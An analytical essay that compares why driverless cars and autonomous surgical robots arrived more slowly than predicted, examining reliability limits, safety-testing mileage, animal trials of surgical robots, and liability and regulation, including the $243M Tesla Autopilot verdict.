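A company that wanted to sell a more autonomous robot in 2026 would have needed trials in patients some years earlier, and researchers had not run them. A search of two large medical databases, covering January 2010 to May 2022, found 129 studies of artificial intelligence for use during robotic operations. Of these, 116 (90%) used computer simulation or inorganic material, nine used tissue outside a living body, four used live pigs, and none involved a human patient. Three-quarters of the studies dealt with help for a surgeon who stayed in control, and only two reached Level 3.

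Four years later, Shahid and colleagues reviewed 220 studies, published up to March 2026, of surgical robots that learn by trial and error or by copying demonstrations. They found no report of a robot that used trial-and-error learning to operate autonomously in a living person, and most of the evidence still came from simulation. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal proofs that the software behaves as intended, or tests designed to meet regulators' requirements. This search and the earlier one covered different kinds of software, so their totals do not measure growth. Laboratory results improved, and in 2025 a Johns Hopkins robot performed gallbladder removals on eight organs outside the body.

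These figures cover robots that learn. The autonomous robots already in hospitals mostly follow a fixed plan, a much older method that is easier to check before the operation.

### What people predicted for surgery

The most ambitious early plans for surgical robots were for operating at a distance. In the 1990s the American military paid for research on remote surgery, hoping that a surgeon in a safe place could operate on a wounded soldier near the front. In September 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, using a robot called Zeus and a fibre-optic link. A surgeon controlled the instruments throughout. No army is known to treat its wounded this way routinely, so the military's hope was not met. That is little evidence about autonomous machines, because the military was hoping for robots controlled by surgeons, which are at the bottom of the autonomy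 scale.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a 2016 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, contains the best-known dated forecast of autonomous surgery. The 352 respondents had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Their median estimate was that machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at driving trucks by 2027 and at working as surgeons by 2053. They were experts on software rather than surgery, and four out of five of those invited did not answer. Even at the height of enthusiasm for driverless cars, the typical respondent expected machine surgeons about 25 years after machine truck drivers, so the absence of autonomous surgeons in 2026 is consistent with the forecast.

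Musk has been much bolder. In April 2025 he wrote that robots would surpass good human surgeons "within a few years" and the best ones within about five. In January 2026 he told the podcast host Peter Diamandis that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, would be better than the best surgeons in about three years. In the 2025 post he pointed to Neuralink, his brain-implant company, which uses a robot to insert electrodes because people can't do it quickly and precisely enough. But inserting electrodes is one repeated movement at positions chosen beforehand. Surgeons also have to decide what to do when the anatomy is not as expected, and Neuralink's robot provides no evidence that machines can do that. Musk's record of predictions about driverless cars is another reason for doubt.

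None of these dates has passed, whereas Ford and GM missed their dates for driverless cars. Lee and colleagues wrote that the popular imagination had always pictured robots performing complex operations with little help from the surgeon, but that expectation had no date. The claim that surgery fell behind its predictions is therefore much weaker than the same claim about cars. It is fairer to say that autonomous surgery has stayed rare, as the surveyed researchers expected.

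Many people close to surgery were not promising autonomous robots. Khanna and colleagues, most of them clinicians or engineers in London, called autonomous surgery "the future" but concluded that machines would not replace surgeons for the foreseeable future. They warned that progress in transport might lead the public to expect the same pace in operating theatres. Shahid and colleagues go further and endorse the view that designers should aim for robots that work with surgeons, not ones that replace them. The carmakers of 2016 wanted to remove the driver, whereas the leading maker of surgical robots sold its machines to surgeons, whom an autonomous robot would displace.

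### Humanoid robots in the operating room

The closest thing so far to the robot Musk described operated on pigs. In July 2026, engineers and surgeons at the University of California San Diego reported two gallbladder removals in *Nature*, according to ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026). A humanoid robot led one operation with a surgeon assisting, and two humanoid robots did the other together.

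Surgeons guided the robots, although the headline suggests machines that operate alone. The advance was in the robots' shape and size. Most surgical robots are large and need a lot of space, while these are smaller, have a head and two arms, and fit where a human assistant would stand. Ryan Broderick, a surgeon at the university, told ABC News that as a proof of concept "it absolutely worked". Two operations on pigs can support that claim, but they can't show that the robots are safe for people. The team regards human trials as a later step.

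The researchers' hopes for the robot are close to the military plans of the 1990s. Shanglei Liu, a colorectal surgeon on the team, imagined using it on a ship or in a village far from a major city. ABC News has also covered an operation that a doctor in Florida performed on a patient in Africa, calling it groundbreaking. Surgeons in New York had first operated across an ocean a quarter of a century earlier.

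## First explanation: the machines were not reliable enough

Many engineers attribute the delay to software that made too many mistakes, and those mistakes took much longer to eliminate than executives expected. On this view, companies removed the driver about as soon as their cars were good enough, and only where they were good enough. Robots don't operate on soft tissue by themselves because they can't yet match a surgeon. Regulators and lawyers may have changed the dates a little, but they didn't determine them. The record of driverless cars fits this explanation quite well. Waymo started in suburban Phoenix, where the streets are wide and the weather is dry, and six years later some of its cars still drove into a construction zone.

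### Why the last 1% of driving takes so long

People are very good at driving, so a machine that gets 99% of it right is not nearly good enough. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, uses national figures of 190 reported crashes (one in about 500,000 miles), 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. The table shows how often a serious error would occur at different levels of reliability, for a person who drives 12,000 miles a year and for Waymo's cars in California, which drove 33.3 million miles between July and September 2026.

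| Share of miles without a serious error | Miles per error | One driver | Waymo's California fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | Every three days | 3,600 a day |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | Every month | 360 a day |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | Every ten months | 36 a day |
| 99.999% | 100,000 | Every eight years | Three or four a day |
| 99.9999% | 1 million | Every 83 years | One every three days |

The top row is quick to reach because a few situations account for most miles: following another car, keeping to a lane, and stopping at a light. A test team can record thousands of examples in a week, and each improvement helps on every trip. Most of the remaining failures come from many different rare cases, such as a mattress lying in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Engineers have to find each case before they can fix it, and each fix removes only a tiny share of the failures.

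Rarer situations take longer to find. Suppose one comes up every 100,000 miles. A test fleet that drives a million miles a year will meet it about ten times a year, which may be enough to learn from. The same fleet will meet a situation that comes up every ten million miles about once in ten years, and the team needs several sightings, some to train the software and others to check that the fix works. So if a company relied on road miles alone, each tenfold improvement in reliability would take about ten times as much driving.

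Andrej Karpathy, who led AI work on Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022, calls the process of making such a system reliable the "march of nines". The essay *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* reproduces much of an October 2025 interview in which he said that each added nine, such as going from 90% to 99%, takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time has only the first nine. He thought his team got through two or three nines in about five years at Tesla. At that pace, software that made a serious error every ten miles would need another eight to twelve years to reach one error in a million miles.

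Karpathy was unsure of his count, so constant work per nine is a rule of thumb, not a measurement. It is also more optimistic than it sounds. If rare cases take ten times as many miles to find at each stage, the work stays constant only when the fleet, simulators and software all improve fast enough to compensate.

His rule does explain why good judges were fooled. Karpathy had what he called a perfect drive around Palo Alto in one of Google's test cars in about 2014, and he thought the technology was very close. Software that makes a serious error every 300 miles is far too unreliable for a taxi service, but a 15-mile ride would still go without one 95 times out of 100. A passenger on a short ride cannot tell a car with two or three nines from one with six, and executives, investors and journalists mostly took short rides.

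A large fleet meets rare cases much more often than one driver does. Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer quoted in the same essay, said that something a driver experiences once in a lifetime happens to Waymo "pretty much every week, or maybe every month". Waymo has grown since then. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 720,000 miles, and Waymo's cars now cover that distance in California about every two days. Waymo's engineers can learn from the additional rare cases, but an error too rare to appear in testing can also turn up in public soon after an expansion.

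Waymo avoided part of the problem by narrowing the task. It chooses the streets its cars may use and keeps detailed maps that show features such as construction zones. When the software can't handle a situation, the car can request help from remote assistance staff. These measures remove many rare cases or pass them to a person, but they also slow expansion, since each new city has streets and local habits that are new to the software.

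Waymo's purchases are some of the best evidence that car supply did not limit the pace of deployment. In 2018 it announced deals for up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. Its fleet in October 2026 was about 4,000 cars, less than 5% of that total. The essay treats the shortfall as a sign that the software wasn't ready. Cost is another possible reason, and Karpathy said that the cars were not yet economical, but if Waymo had believed in 2018 that its software was nearly finished, it would have had little reason to buy so few.

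### How learned software fails

Rare cases are more of a problem because engineers can't list them in advance. This is partly due to how the software works. Engineers train it on labelled images and recorded drives, and it estimates what is in a new scene and what will happen next. The estimates are good when the scene resembles the training examples.

Missy Cummings, an engineer who began advising the American road-safety regulator in late 2021, described failures of this kind in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an article for IEEE Spectrum. In March 2023 a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise, its software had predicted the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The car's lidar, a laser range finder, had located the bus correctly, but the software rejected that reading. The crash surprised experts, many of whom had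 thought such a collision nearly impossible for a car with so many sensors.

In another crash, in June 2022, a Cruise car began a left turn, wrongly predicted that an oncoming Prius was about to turn as well, and stopped in the middle of the intersection. The Prius, which was going too fast to turn there, hit it, and people in both cars were hurt. Long buses and left turns across traffic are ordinary to human drivers. A case can be rare for the software because of a combination of details that no person would notice, so engineers can't find all the rare cases by imagining odd events on the road.

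Cummings also describes "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022 the regulator had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models, and the cause was still unknown. She adds that fixes don't last, because conditions change. New types of scooter appear, or a fleet moves to a city with different buses, and the software's estimates get worse until engineers retrain it. If she is right, engineers have to redo part of the work on each nine of reliability.

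In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that this kind of software depends on the world resembling its training examples, whereas a person can reason about something new. Someone who has never driven near a parade can see a crowd in the road and realize it's best to wait. Marcus first said this in a 2016 interview, which he reprinted in 2023, days after California had let Cruise and Waymo expand in San Francisco and a driverless car had got stuck in wet concrete. He concluded that nobody had worked out how to build a driverless car that could handle rare cases, and that the field might need different methods.

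Developers agreed with Marcus about the difficulty. In a 2021 talk quoted in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, Drago Anguelov, a Waymo vice-president, said that getting machine learning to handle cases with almost no examples was "still an open research problem". His answer was to add rules written by experts. But Marcus's conclusion now looks too strong. Waymo provides about half a million rides a week using software that learns from examples, so the methods he doubted are good enough for a paid service on selected streets. Marcus also conceded that rain and snow had become less of a problem since 2016. His argument holds up better for a car that can drive anywhere, which still does not exist.

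### How many miles would prove a car safe

Even a company that had solved enough rare cases would have had trouble showing it, because fatal crashes are so uncommon. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving that would take.

If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous as the average driver, with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it would still have about a 34% chance of covering that distance without a death. When deaths are rare and independent, the chance of seeing none is *e* to the power of minus the expected number, which is the death rate times the distance. A clean record over 100 million miles is therefore weak evidence that a car is safer than the average driver.

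To show with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers, it must travel far enough without a death that a car with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. That distance is reached when the expected number of deaths at the human rate is 3.0, because *e* to the power of minus 3.0 is about 0.05. Dividing 3.0 by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. In Kalra and Paddock's example, a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

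Estimating a driverless car's actual death rate takes far more test driving than showing that the rate is no worse than the human one. To estimate it to within 20% either way, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not settle whether the cars were safe before the public began to use them.

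Waymo had logged 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the RAND distance. Had there been no deaths, those miles would have given about 94.7% confidence. The miles Waymo added in California alone took its total past 275 million during the summer.

But Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The national rate of 1.09 includes every death regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one, even though it would be unfair to blame the Waymo. Each death raises the required distance. The same method gives 435 million miles for one death, 578 million for two and 711 million for three. A company that counts only the deaths its cars caused would need a human rate that counts only the deaths drivers caused,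 which is much harder to find.

Even 275 million miles without a death would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because Waymo has changed its software many times and older versions drove the early miles. Its cars have also driven mostly on city streets, while the national death rate includes rural highways. Reported injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so the same calculation for injuries requires only 3.9 million miles. For this reason, researchers who compare Waymo with human drivers rely mainly on less serious crashes.

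Waymo opened to the public in 2020 with far fewer than 275 million driverless miles, and no regulator had asked for that many, so the burden of proof did not delay the first services. The calculation shows that nobody who promised driverless cars for 2020 could have known from test mileage that they would be as safe as human drivers. It also gives a cautious company a reason to expand slowly, since the company can learn its cars' fatality rate only by letting them drive.

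### Why living tissue is harder than bone

Surgical robots that operate on tissue by themselves mostly do so where the tissue is predictable. Bone keeps its shape between the scan and the operation, and a surgeon can fix it in place, so TSolution One can cut along a plan made in advance. Soft tissue, however, moves as the patient breathes, stretches when an instrument pulls on it, swells, and bleeds, obscuring the camera's view. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, say that planning before the operation, as for rigid tissue, is not viable in these conditions.

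*Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a review of autonomous surgery, compares the patient's anatomy to the highway and the instruments to the car. Most research has focused on the instruments. Anatomy differs from one patient to the next, it moves when the bowel contracts, and different organs can have similar textures. According to the review, this would probably delay fully autonomous surgery for a long time.

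Khanna and colleagues argue that surgery is less predictable than driving, because even routine operations produce unexpected findings and earlier surgery changes the anatomy, while driving has fewer variables and regular traffic patterns. This comparison is doubtful, since carmakers also believed that traffic was regular and then ran into rare cases. Their point about sensors is better. A car can carry large sensors on its roof, but a sensor inside the body has to be tiny and accurate, survive sterilisation and electrical currents, and not get in the way of the instrument it sits on.

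Surgical data are also scarce. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset for robots learning part of a gallbladder operation, contains about 20 hours of recordings from 34 pig gallbladders outside the body. Waymo's cars collected more than a million hours of driving in California last summer, assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour. A car's sensors can also record a trace of everything a human driver does, but in ordinary keyhole surgery the hospital keeps at most the video, and the exact movements of the surgeon's instruments are lost.

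The shortage of surgical data is partly a matter of access, unlike the problems of blood and breathing, which are purely technical. A da Vinci robot records the surgeon's movements as a by-product, and surgeons did more than three million da Vinci operations in 2025. If researchers had even 1% of those recordings, with the steps labelled, they would have thousands of times more material than *ImitateCholec* contains.

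### STAR: sewing bowel in pigs

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, is the best-documented attempt to automate a whole soft-tissue task in living animals. Saeidi and colleagues, mainly at Johns Hopkins University, used it to join two cut ends of small bowel through keyhole incisions. If the join leaks, bowel contents escape into the abdomen.

One of STAR's two robotic arms holds a motorised sewing tool. The other holds a camera that detects fluorescent markers placed on the bowel and measures the bowel's shape in three dimensions. A neural network tracks the markers to detect the pause between breaths. The software then draws up two plans for the stitches, discards any that would make the tool hit the tissue, and shows the rest to an operator, who picks one. STAR places a stitch, waits while an assistant clears the loose thread, pulls the stitch tight and takes new measurements. If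 the tissue has moved more than 3 millimetres, STAR prompts the operator to start a new plan. If a stitch misses, the operator shifts the tool slightly and has STAR repeat it.

STAR placed 83% of 118 stitches in artificial bowel correctly at the first attempt. Its stitches were more evenly spaced than those of surgeons who sewed by hand or with a da Vinci robot. It took 55 minutes on average, compared with 32 for surgeons using da Vinci, partly because it had to keep replanning when the tissue moved.

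Then the team operated on four live pigs, and the rate fell to 66%. Of 86 stitches, 29 needed a manual adjustment. The pigs differed in size, which affected how well the tool could reach. Gas leaked from the abdomen, the skin flexed, and swollen bowel did not always fit the tool's jaw. The researchers had also added human checks for safety, including approval each time STAR fired the needle. The operations took 62 minutes on average, compared with 26 for a surgeon who operated on one pig by hand.

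The surgeon did no better than STAR on first attempts, placing 12 of 21 stitches (57%) without repositioning the needle. But the surgeon noticed and corrected each miss, while STAR needed an operator to do that. First-attempt success rates make the robot look about as reliable as the surgeon, but the ability to notice and repair errors matters more.

The four pigs STAR operated on were all alive a week later, and their wounds had healed much like the control animal's. Saeidi and colleagues report that STAR could match expert surgeons on leaks, but their measurements don't show this. The surgeon's join held to 1.2 pounds per square inch, the limit of the test, and so did two of STAR's. STAR's other two gave way at 0.23 and 0.12. With only one pig for comparison, we can't tell whether the difference was luck.

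### SRT-H: eight gallbladders out of eight

A later robot from Johns Hopkins could correct itself. In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a da Vinci robot did the part of a gallbladder removal that involves clipping the duct and artery leading to the gallbladder and cutting between the clips. This phase has 17 steps, such as grabbing the gallbladder and placing the second clip on the left tube. The robot did not do the rest of the operation, which includes finding the duct and artery under fat and freeing the gallbladder from the liver.

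*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes the design. The team recorded about 17 hours of people using the robot to perform the 17 steps on 34 pig tissues outside the body. Annotators labelled each step in plain words and labelled the surgeons' corrections with instructions such as "move right arm to the right". Kim and colleagues trained two neural networks on these recordings and labels. Every three seconds, the upper network uses recent camera images to produce an instruction, either the next step or a correction. The lower network turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement.

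The robot completed all 17 steps on all eight gallbladders, none of which it had been trained on. People loaded the clips and changed the tools but did not correct it. It corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. In a preliminary comparison, it was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon but moved more smoothly. For that comparison, the team altered the instruments so that they did not clip or cut, which let the robot and the surgeon work on the same tissue.

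Eight successful operations are too few to support lead author Ji Woong Kim's claim, quoted in Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*, that the work showed AI models "can be made reliable enough for surgical autonomy". A robot that failed in 31% of operations would still succeed eight times in a row about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). So at 95% confidence the data rule out only failure rates above 31%, and no surgeon who failed that often would be allowed to continue.

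The number of steps in the operation makes the problem worse. If every step succeeds 99% of the time and no error can be repaired, all 17 steps succeed only 84% of the time. For the whole phase to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.94% of the time. This is why self-correction was the main advance in SRT-H. A robot that can recover from a missed grab doesn't need such high reliability at each step, as long as it makes no errors that can't be repaired, such as cutting the wrong duct.

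By commonly cited estimates, surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly three to five of every thousand keyhole gallbladder removals. By Kalra and Paddock's reasoning, a robot would need to do 600 to 1,000 operations in a row without such an injury to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. Surgeons at a busy hospital do that many in a year or two, so this would be a far smaller test than driving 275 million miles. But each operation would be on a patient, and the tests so far have involved no bleeding or breathing.

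### A follow-up in live rabbits

The nearest thing to a follow-up in living animals is *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (September 2026), by another group, Yee, Oh and colleagues at Seoul National University and a company called Rosota. To get around the shortage of data, they clipped small sensors to ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded surgeons removing the appendix from four live rabbits, which gave them 849 recordings totalling 135 minutes. They trained a neural network on these recordings and let it control two robotic arms in four other rabbits.

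The robot completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. Each time, it moved the instruments from the first approach to the final cut, which it made with an electrically heated instrument, without the surgeon touching them. These runs took 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth rabbit, one arm started in a bad position and the controller stopped it before the network had done anything, so the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week.

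The robot did not detect how far the operation had progressed, so the surgeon pressed a key to move it from grasping to lifting to cutting. Yee and colleagues had built software to identify the stage from the camera images, but on the day of the operation its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time. The images differed from those it was trained on, a problem that driverless cars also have. Three successes in four attempts are, by themselves, also compatible with a true failure rate as high as 75%.

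Engineers usually check a network by measuring how closely it copies recorded human movements. As Yee and colleagues let more of the network adapt to surgery, copying error fell steadily, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument pushed dangerously hard rose from 6% to 69%. Practice on dead tissue also helped little once they had enough recordings from live animals. Both findings mean that cheap, safe testing is less informative about what will happen in a patient.

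Shahid and colleagues found the same gap between simulation and reality elsewhere. Only seven of the 220 studies in their review tested a task both in simulation and on a real robot. In the worst of these comparisons, the success rate was 50 percentage points lower on the real robot, though in one case the real robot did slightly better.

### Does reliability explain the difference between cars and surgery?

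For cars, the engineering explanation accounts for most of the pattern. As it predicts, services opened first on easy streets, the remaining failures involved unusual scenes, and companies expanded slowly even after they had shown that the cars could drive with no one inside. It also explains why Tesla, which aimed for one system that works nearly everywhere and could draw data from its customers' cars, still sells them a supervised driving system.

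Limited reliability also explains the split within surgery. Robots on sale already cut predictable tissue such as bone, but none sews soft tissue such as bowel on its own. The FDA first cleared ARTAS, the hair-transplant robot, in 2011, nine years before Waymo opened driverless rides to the public. Surgery therefore reached autonomy before driving for some predictable tissue, but has not extended it to soft tissue.

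Autonomous surgery may have stalled partly because surgeons can't narrow the problem as much as driving companies can. Waymo chooses which streets to serve and drives each of them thousands of times, whereas every gallbladder removal involves a new patient. A hospital could still narrow the problem somewhat by limiting an autonomous robot to thin patients with no earlier surgery and no inflammation. But a car can usually stop at the kerb when something goes wrong, while a robot halfway through cutting an artery can't stop safely, so the surgical robot probably needs higher reliability before anyone lets it work unsupervised.

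It is hard to treat reliability as the cause of the delay in surgery, because researchers have hardly tried to improve it there. Driverless cars had received over $100 billion by 2023, according to Marcus, and test fleets had driven millions of miles with safety drivers. SRT-H and the Seoul robot each learned from less than a day of recordings, and nobody has reported testing either in a person. The published results can't show whether poor reliability is keeping money and patients away or a lack of money and patients is keeping reliability poor. Safety rules also limit learning from real patients, for good reasons, and this helps keep reliability poor.

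Engineers can estimate how often a car or a robot fails, but someone else has to decide whether that is reliable enough. Waymo opened in Phoenix long before it could have shown that its cars killed fewer people than human drivers do, because Arizona allowed it and the company accepted the risk. California's freeway ban in November 2026 was likewise a judgement about how many failures to accept.

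## Second explanation: liability, regulation and public tolerance

Some people argue that the law kept humans at the controls after machines could have managed without them. The victim of a careless driver or surgeon usually has a claim against that person, but when a machine does the work alone, the claim moves to the company that made or runs it. A company can therefore save money by keeping a human responsible. On this view, carmakers sell supervised driving systems and robot makers sell tools that surgeons control as much for legal reasons as for technical ones.

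People who hold this view usually add that regulators wrote their rules for human drivers and surgeons, so a machine that works alone needs special permission. They also say the public forgives a tired driver but not a faulty machine.

Few lawyers would dispute that the liability claim moves to the company, but it is much less clear that companies fear such claims enough to hold back a machine that works.

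### Negligence and product liability

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The victim has to show that the other person owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm. A driver who hits a pedestrian while reading a text message is negligent. A surgeon whose patient suffers a known complication may not be negligent, because complications sometimes happen even when the surgeon takes reasonable care.

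Product liability law lets victims sue the company that made or sold a faulty product. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) describes the three kinds of defect that American courts recognise. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a car with one cracked brake line. The maker is then strictly liable, meaning it is liable even if it took every possible care. A design defect affects every copy of the product. Courts in most states weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it, and the victim generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The third kind is a failure to warn buyers about a danger.

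Driving software doesn't fit these categories well. Every car in a fleet may run the same program, so when Cruise's software misjudged the length of a bus, the fault was probably in the design. A victim would then have to use documents the company treats as secret to propose a better design for a neural network that its own engineers can't fully explain. Tschider concludes that many people hurt by such systems would get no compensation. The European Union has tried to reduce this problem with a directive that covers products sold from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

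If Tschider is right, American law favors the makers of these systems, so fear of lawsuits is a weak explanation for the delay. But makers that already win most of their cases might win more if they could blame a human.

### The human as a legal shield

Tschider lists several reasons for putting a person "in the loop". Some machines can't work without a person, and some need one to catch their errors. A person can also absorb liability that would otherwise fall on the maker, and she thinks this lets companies sell unsafe products.

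Her main example is Tesla. Its manuals told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, watch the road and be ready to act at all times, and its warranty documents referred to those instructions. When a driver sued after a crash, Tesla could argue that the driver had ignored them. Most American states reduce a victim's compensation by their share of the fault, and a few deny it to anyone even slightly at fault. Tesla won two jury trials in California in 2023 by blaming the drivers. Whether those drivers could realistically have followed the manual is a separate question about human attention.

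Pasquale (2024) makes a similar argument about medicine in *The Price of Autonomy*, suggesting that even a purely profit-minded robot maker may want a human in the loop, partly because people use the product better and partly to deflect liability. American courts have several doctrines that move responsibility from the maker of a device to the professional who uses it. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, for example, a maker can meet its duty to patients by warning the doctor.

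Pasquale proposes different liability rules for machines that assist surgeons and machines that replace them. If a robot assisting a surgeon has a feature meant to stop the surgeon from cutting a tendon, and that feature fails, the patient should be able to sue both the maker and the surgeon but would have to prove negligence. If the machine had replaced the surgeon, its designer, manufacturer and seller would be strictly liable for preventable harm. He worries that under a negligence rule, a company could use good average results to avoid paying patients from a group that was missing from its data. Under strict liability, the company could still argue for lower damages by showing how its machine compares with human surgeons.

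Holding a robot's maker strictly liable, while surgeons are liable only for negligence, can penalise a safer product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surgeons injure four patients in every thousand, one of them through negligence. The surgeons and their insurers would pay for that one injury. The maker of a robot that injured two patients in every thousand would pay for both, and so would pay twice as much even though its robot injured half as many people. Letting the maker argue for lower damages reduces this penalty but may not remove it.

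In Brookings' *When medical robots fail*, Pasquale writes that the strict liability rule he proposes would deter companies from automating too early in fields that still need human expertise. But most courts have not adopted this rule, so it can't have caused the delay that has already happened.

His evidence that liability is already slowing autonomy is thin. He gives the example of Sedasys, a machine that adjusted the dose of a sedative during procedures such as colonoscopies. The FDA approved it in 2013 on the condition that an anaesthesia professional was immediately available, and Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2016 after weak sales. Neither the regulator's condition nor the weak sales shows that lawsuits were the problem.

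### The Florida verdict against Tesla

A federal jury verdict in Miami in August 2025 showed that having a human driver does not fully protect a carmaker from liability. The case arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot and bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

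Tesla said that the driver alone was to blame. According to Wood Smith Henning & Berman, a law firm that analysed the case from the defence side, the plaintiffs mainly argued that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla's marketing had led drivers to trust it too much. They said it was defective because drivers could switch it on in unsuitable places and because it checked their attention mainly through their grip on the steering wheel.

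The jury put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla owes $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

The victims had bought nothing from Tesla, read no manual and accepted no risk, so Tesla couldn't use their conduct against them. Anyone a car might hit is in the same position, which matters a great deal for the shield argument. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first such case with a victim from outside the car.

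Tesla has appealed, and the case was still before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, in September 2026 (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association also wants the court to reverse the verdict, arguing that it would punish carmakers for the behaviour of reckless drivers (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia argue that punitive damages this large deter useful innovation. They want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (凤凰网, 2026, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, a Chinese republication of a report by the car site Electrek). That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

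The innovation argument depends on how often juries would do this. Suppose driverless cars killed people at the average American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the company paid $243 million for each death, the cost would be about $2.65 a mile, which could ruin a taxi service. At $5 million per death, it would be about five cents a mile, which the company could add to the fare. Most of the Florida award was punishment for Tesla's conduct, so it is a poor guide to the cost of an ordinary fatal crash.

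The verdict also changes the incentive to keep a human in charge. Tesla has to pay even though a person was driving, and it had settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits by February, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. It kept removing employees from its Austin taxis during 2026, leaving no driver to share the blame. If fear of liability were the main reason for keeping people in cars, Tesla would have been unlikely to do this.

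### Carmakers that accepted liability

Volvo's chief executive said in October 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Mercedes-Benz later made a similar commitment for Drive Pilot, the Level 3 system it began selling in Germany in 2022. Neither company needed a change in the law to make its commitment.

But Drive Pilot worked only on certain motorways, in good conditions, and at first only up to 60 kilometres per hour. Mercedes accepted liability only within these limits, where it was confident in its software. This suggests that liability makes the existing reliability problem more expensive, and that a company with reliable enough software can bear the cost. In January 2026 the German press reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class because few customers wanted it.

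Waymo doesn't have a driver to blame either. It has carried on expanding despite its liability for whatever its software does wrong.

The United Kingdom has settled much of the liability question by statute. Under a 2018 law, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the maker. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is on. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver. The government has planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so it is too early to tell from Britain whether clear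 liability rules bring driverless cars sooner.

### Who regulates driverless cars in the United States

The federal government regulates vehicles, and the states regulate driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags. Carmakers certify that their cars comply, and NHTSA can investigate and order recalls afterwards. States license drivers, write traffic laws and decide whether a car may use their roads with nobody driving it.

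The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) points out that the federal standards assume a human driver. A company can avoid most of the difficulty by adding its equipment to an ordinary car and leaving the unused steering wheel and pedals in place, as Waymo did with its Jaguars.

The standards are an obstacle for a car built without those controls. GM asked for an exemption for the Cruise Origin, a van with no steering wheel, but never received a decision. It shelved the van in 2024, partly because of the regulatory uncertainty. But on 30 July 2026 NHTSA let Zoox operate 2,500 of its pods commercially for two years, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. The government also proposed in June to drop the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA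 Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*.

In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals, which would have needed an exemption too. But Ford could have started its taxi service with ordinary cars, as Waymo did, so this rule alone can't explain why the service never launched.

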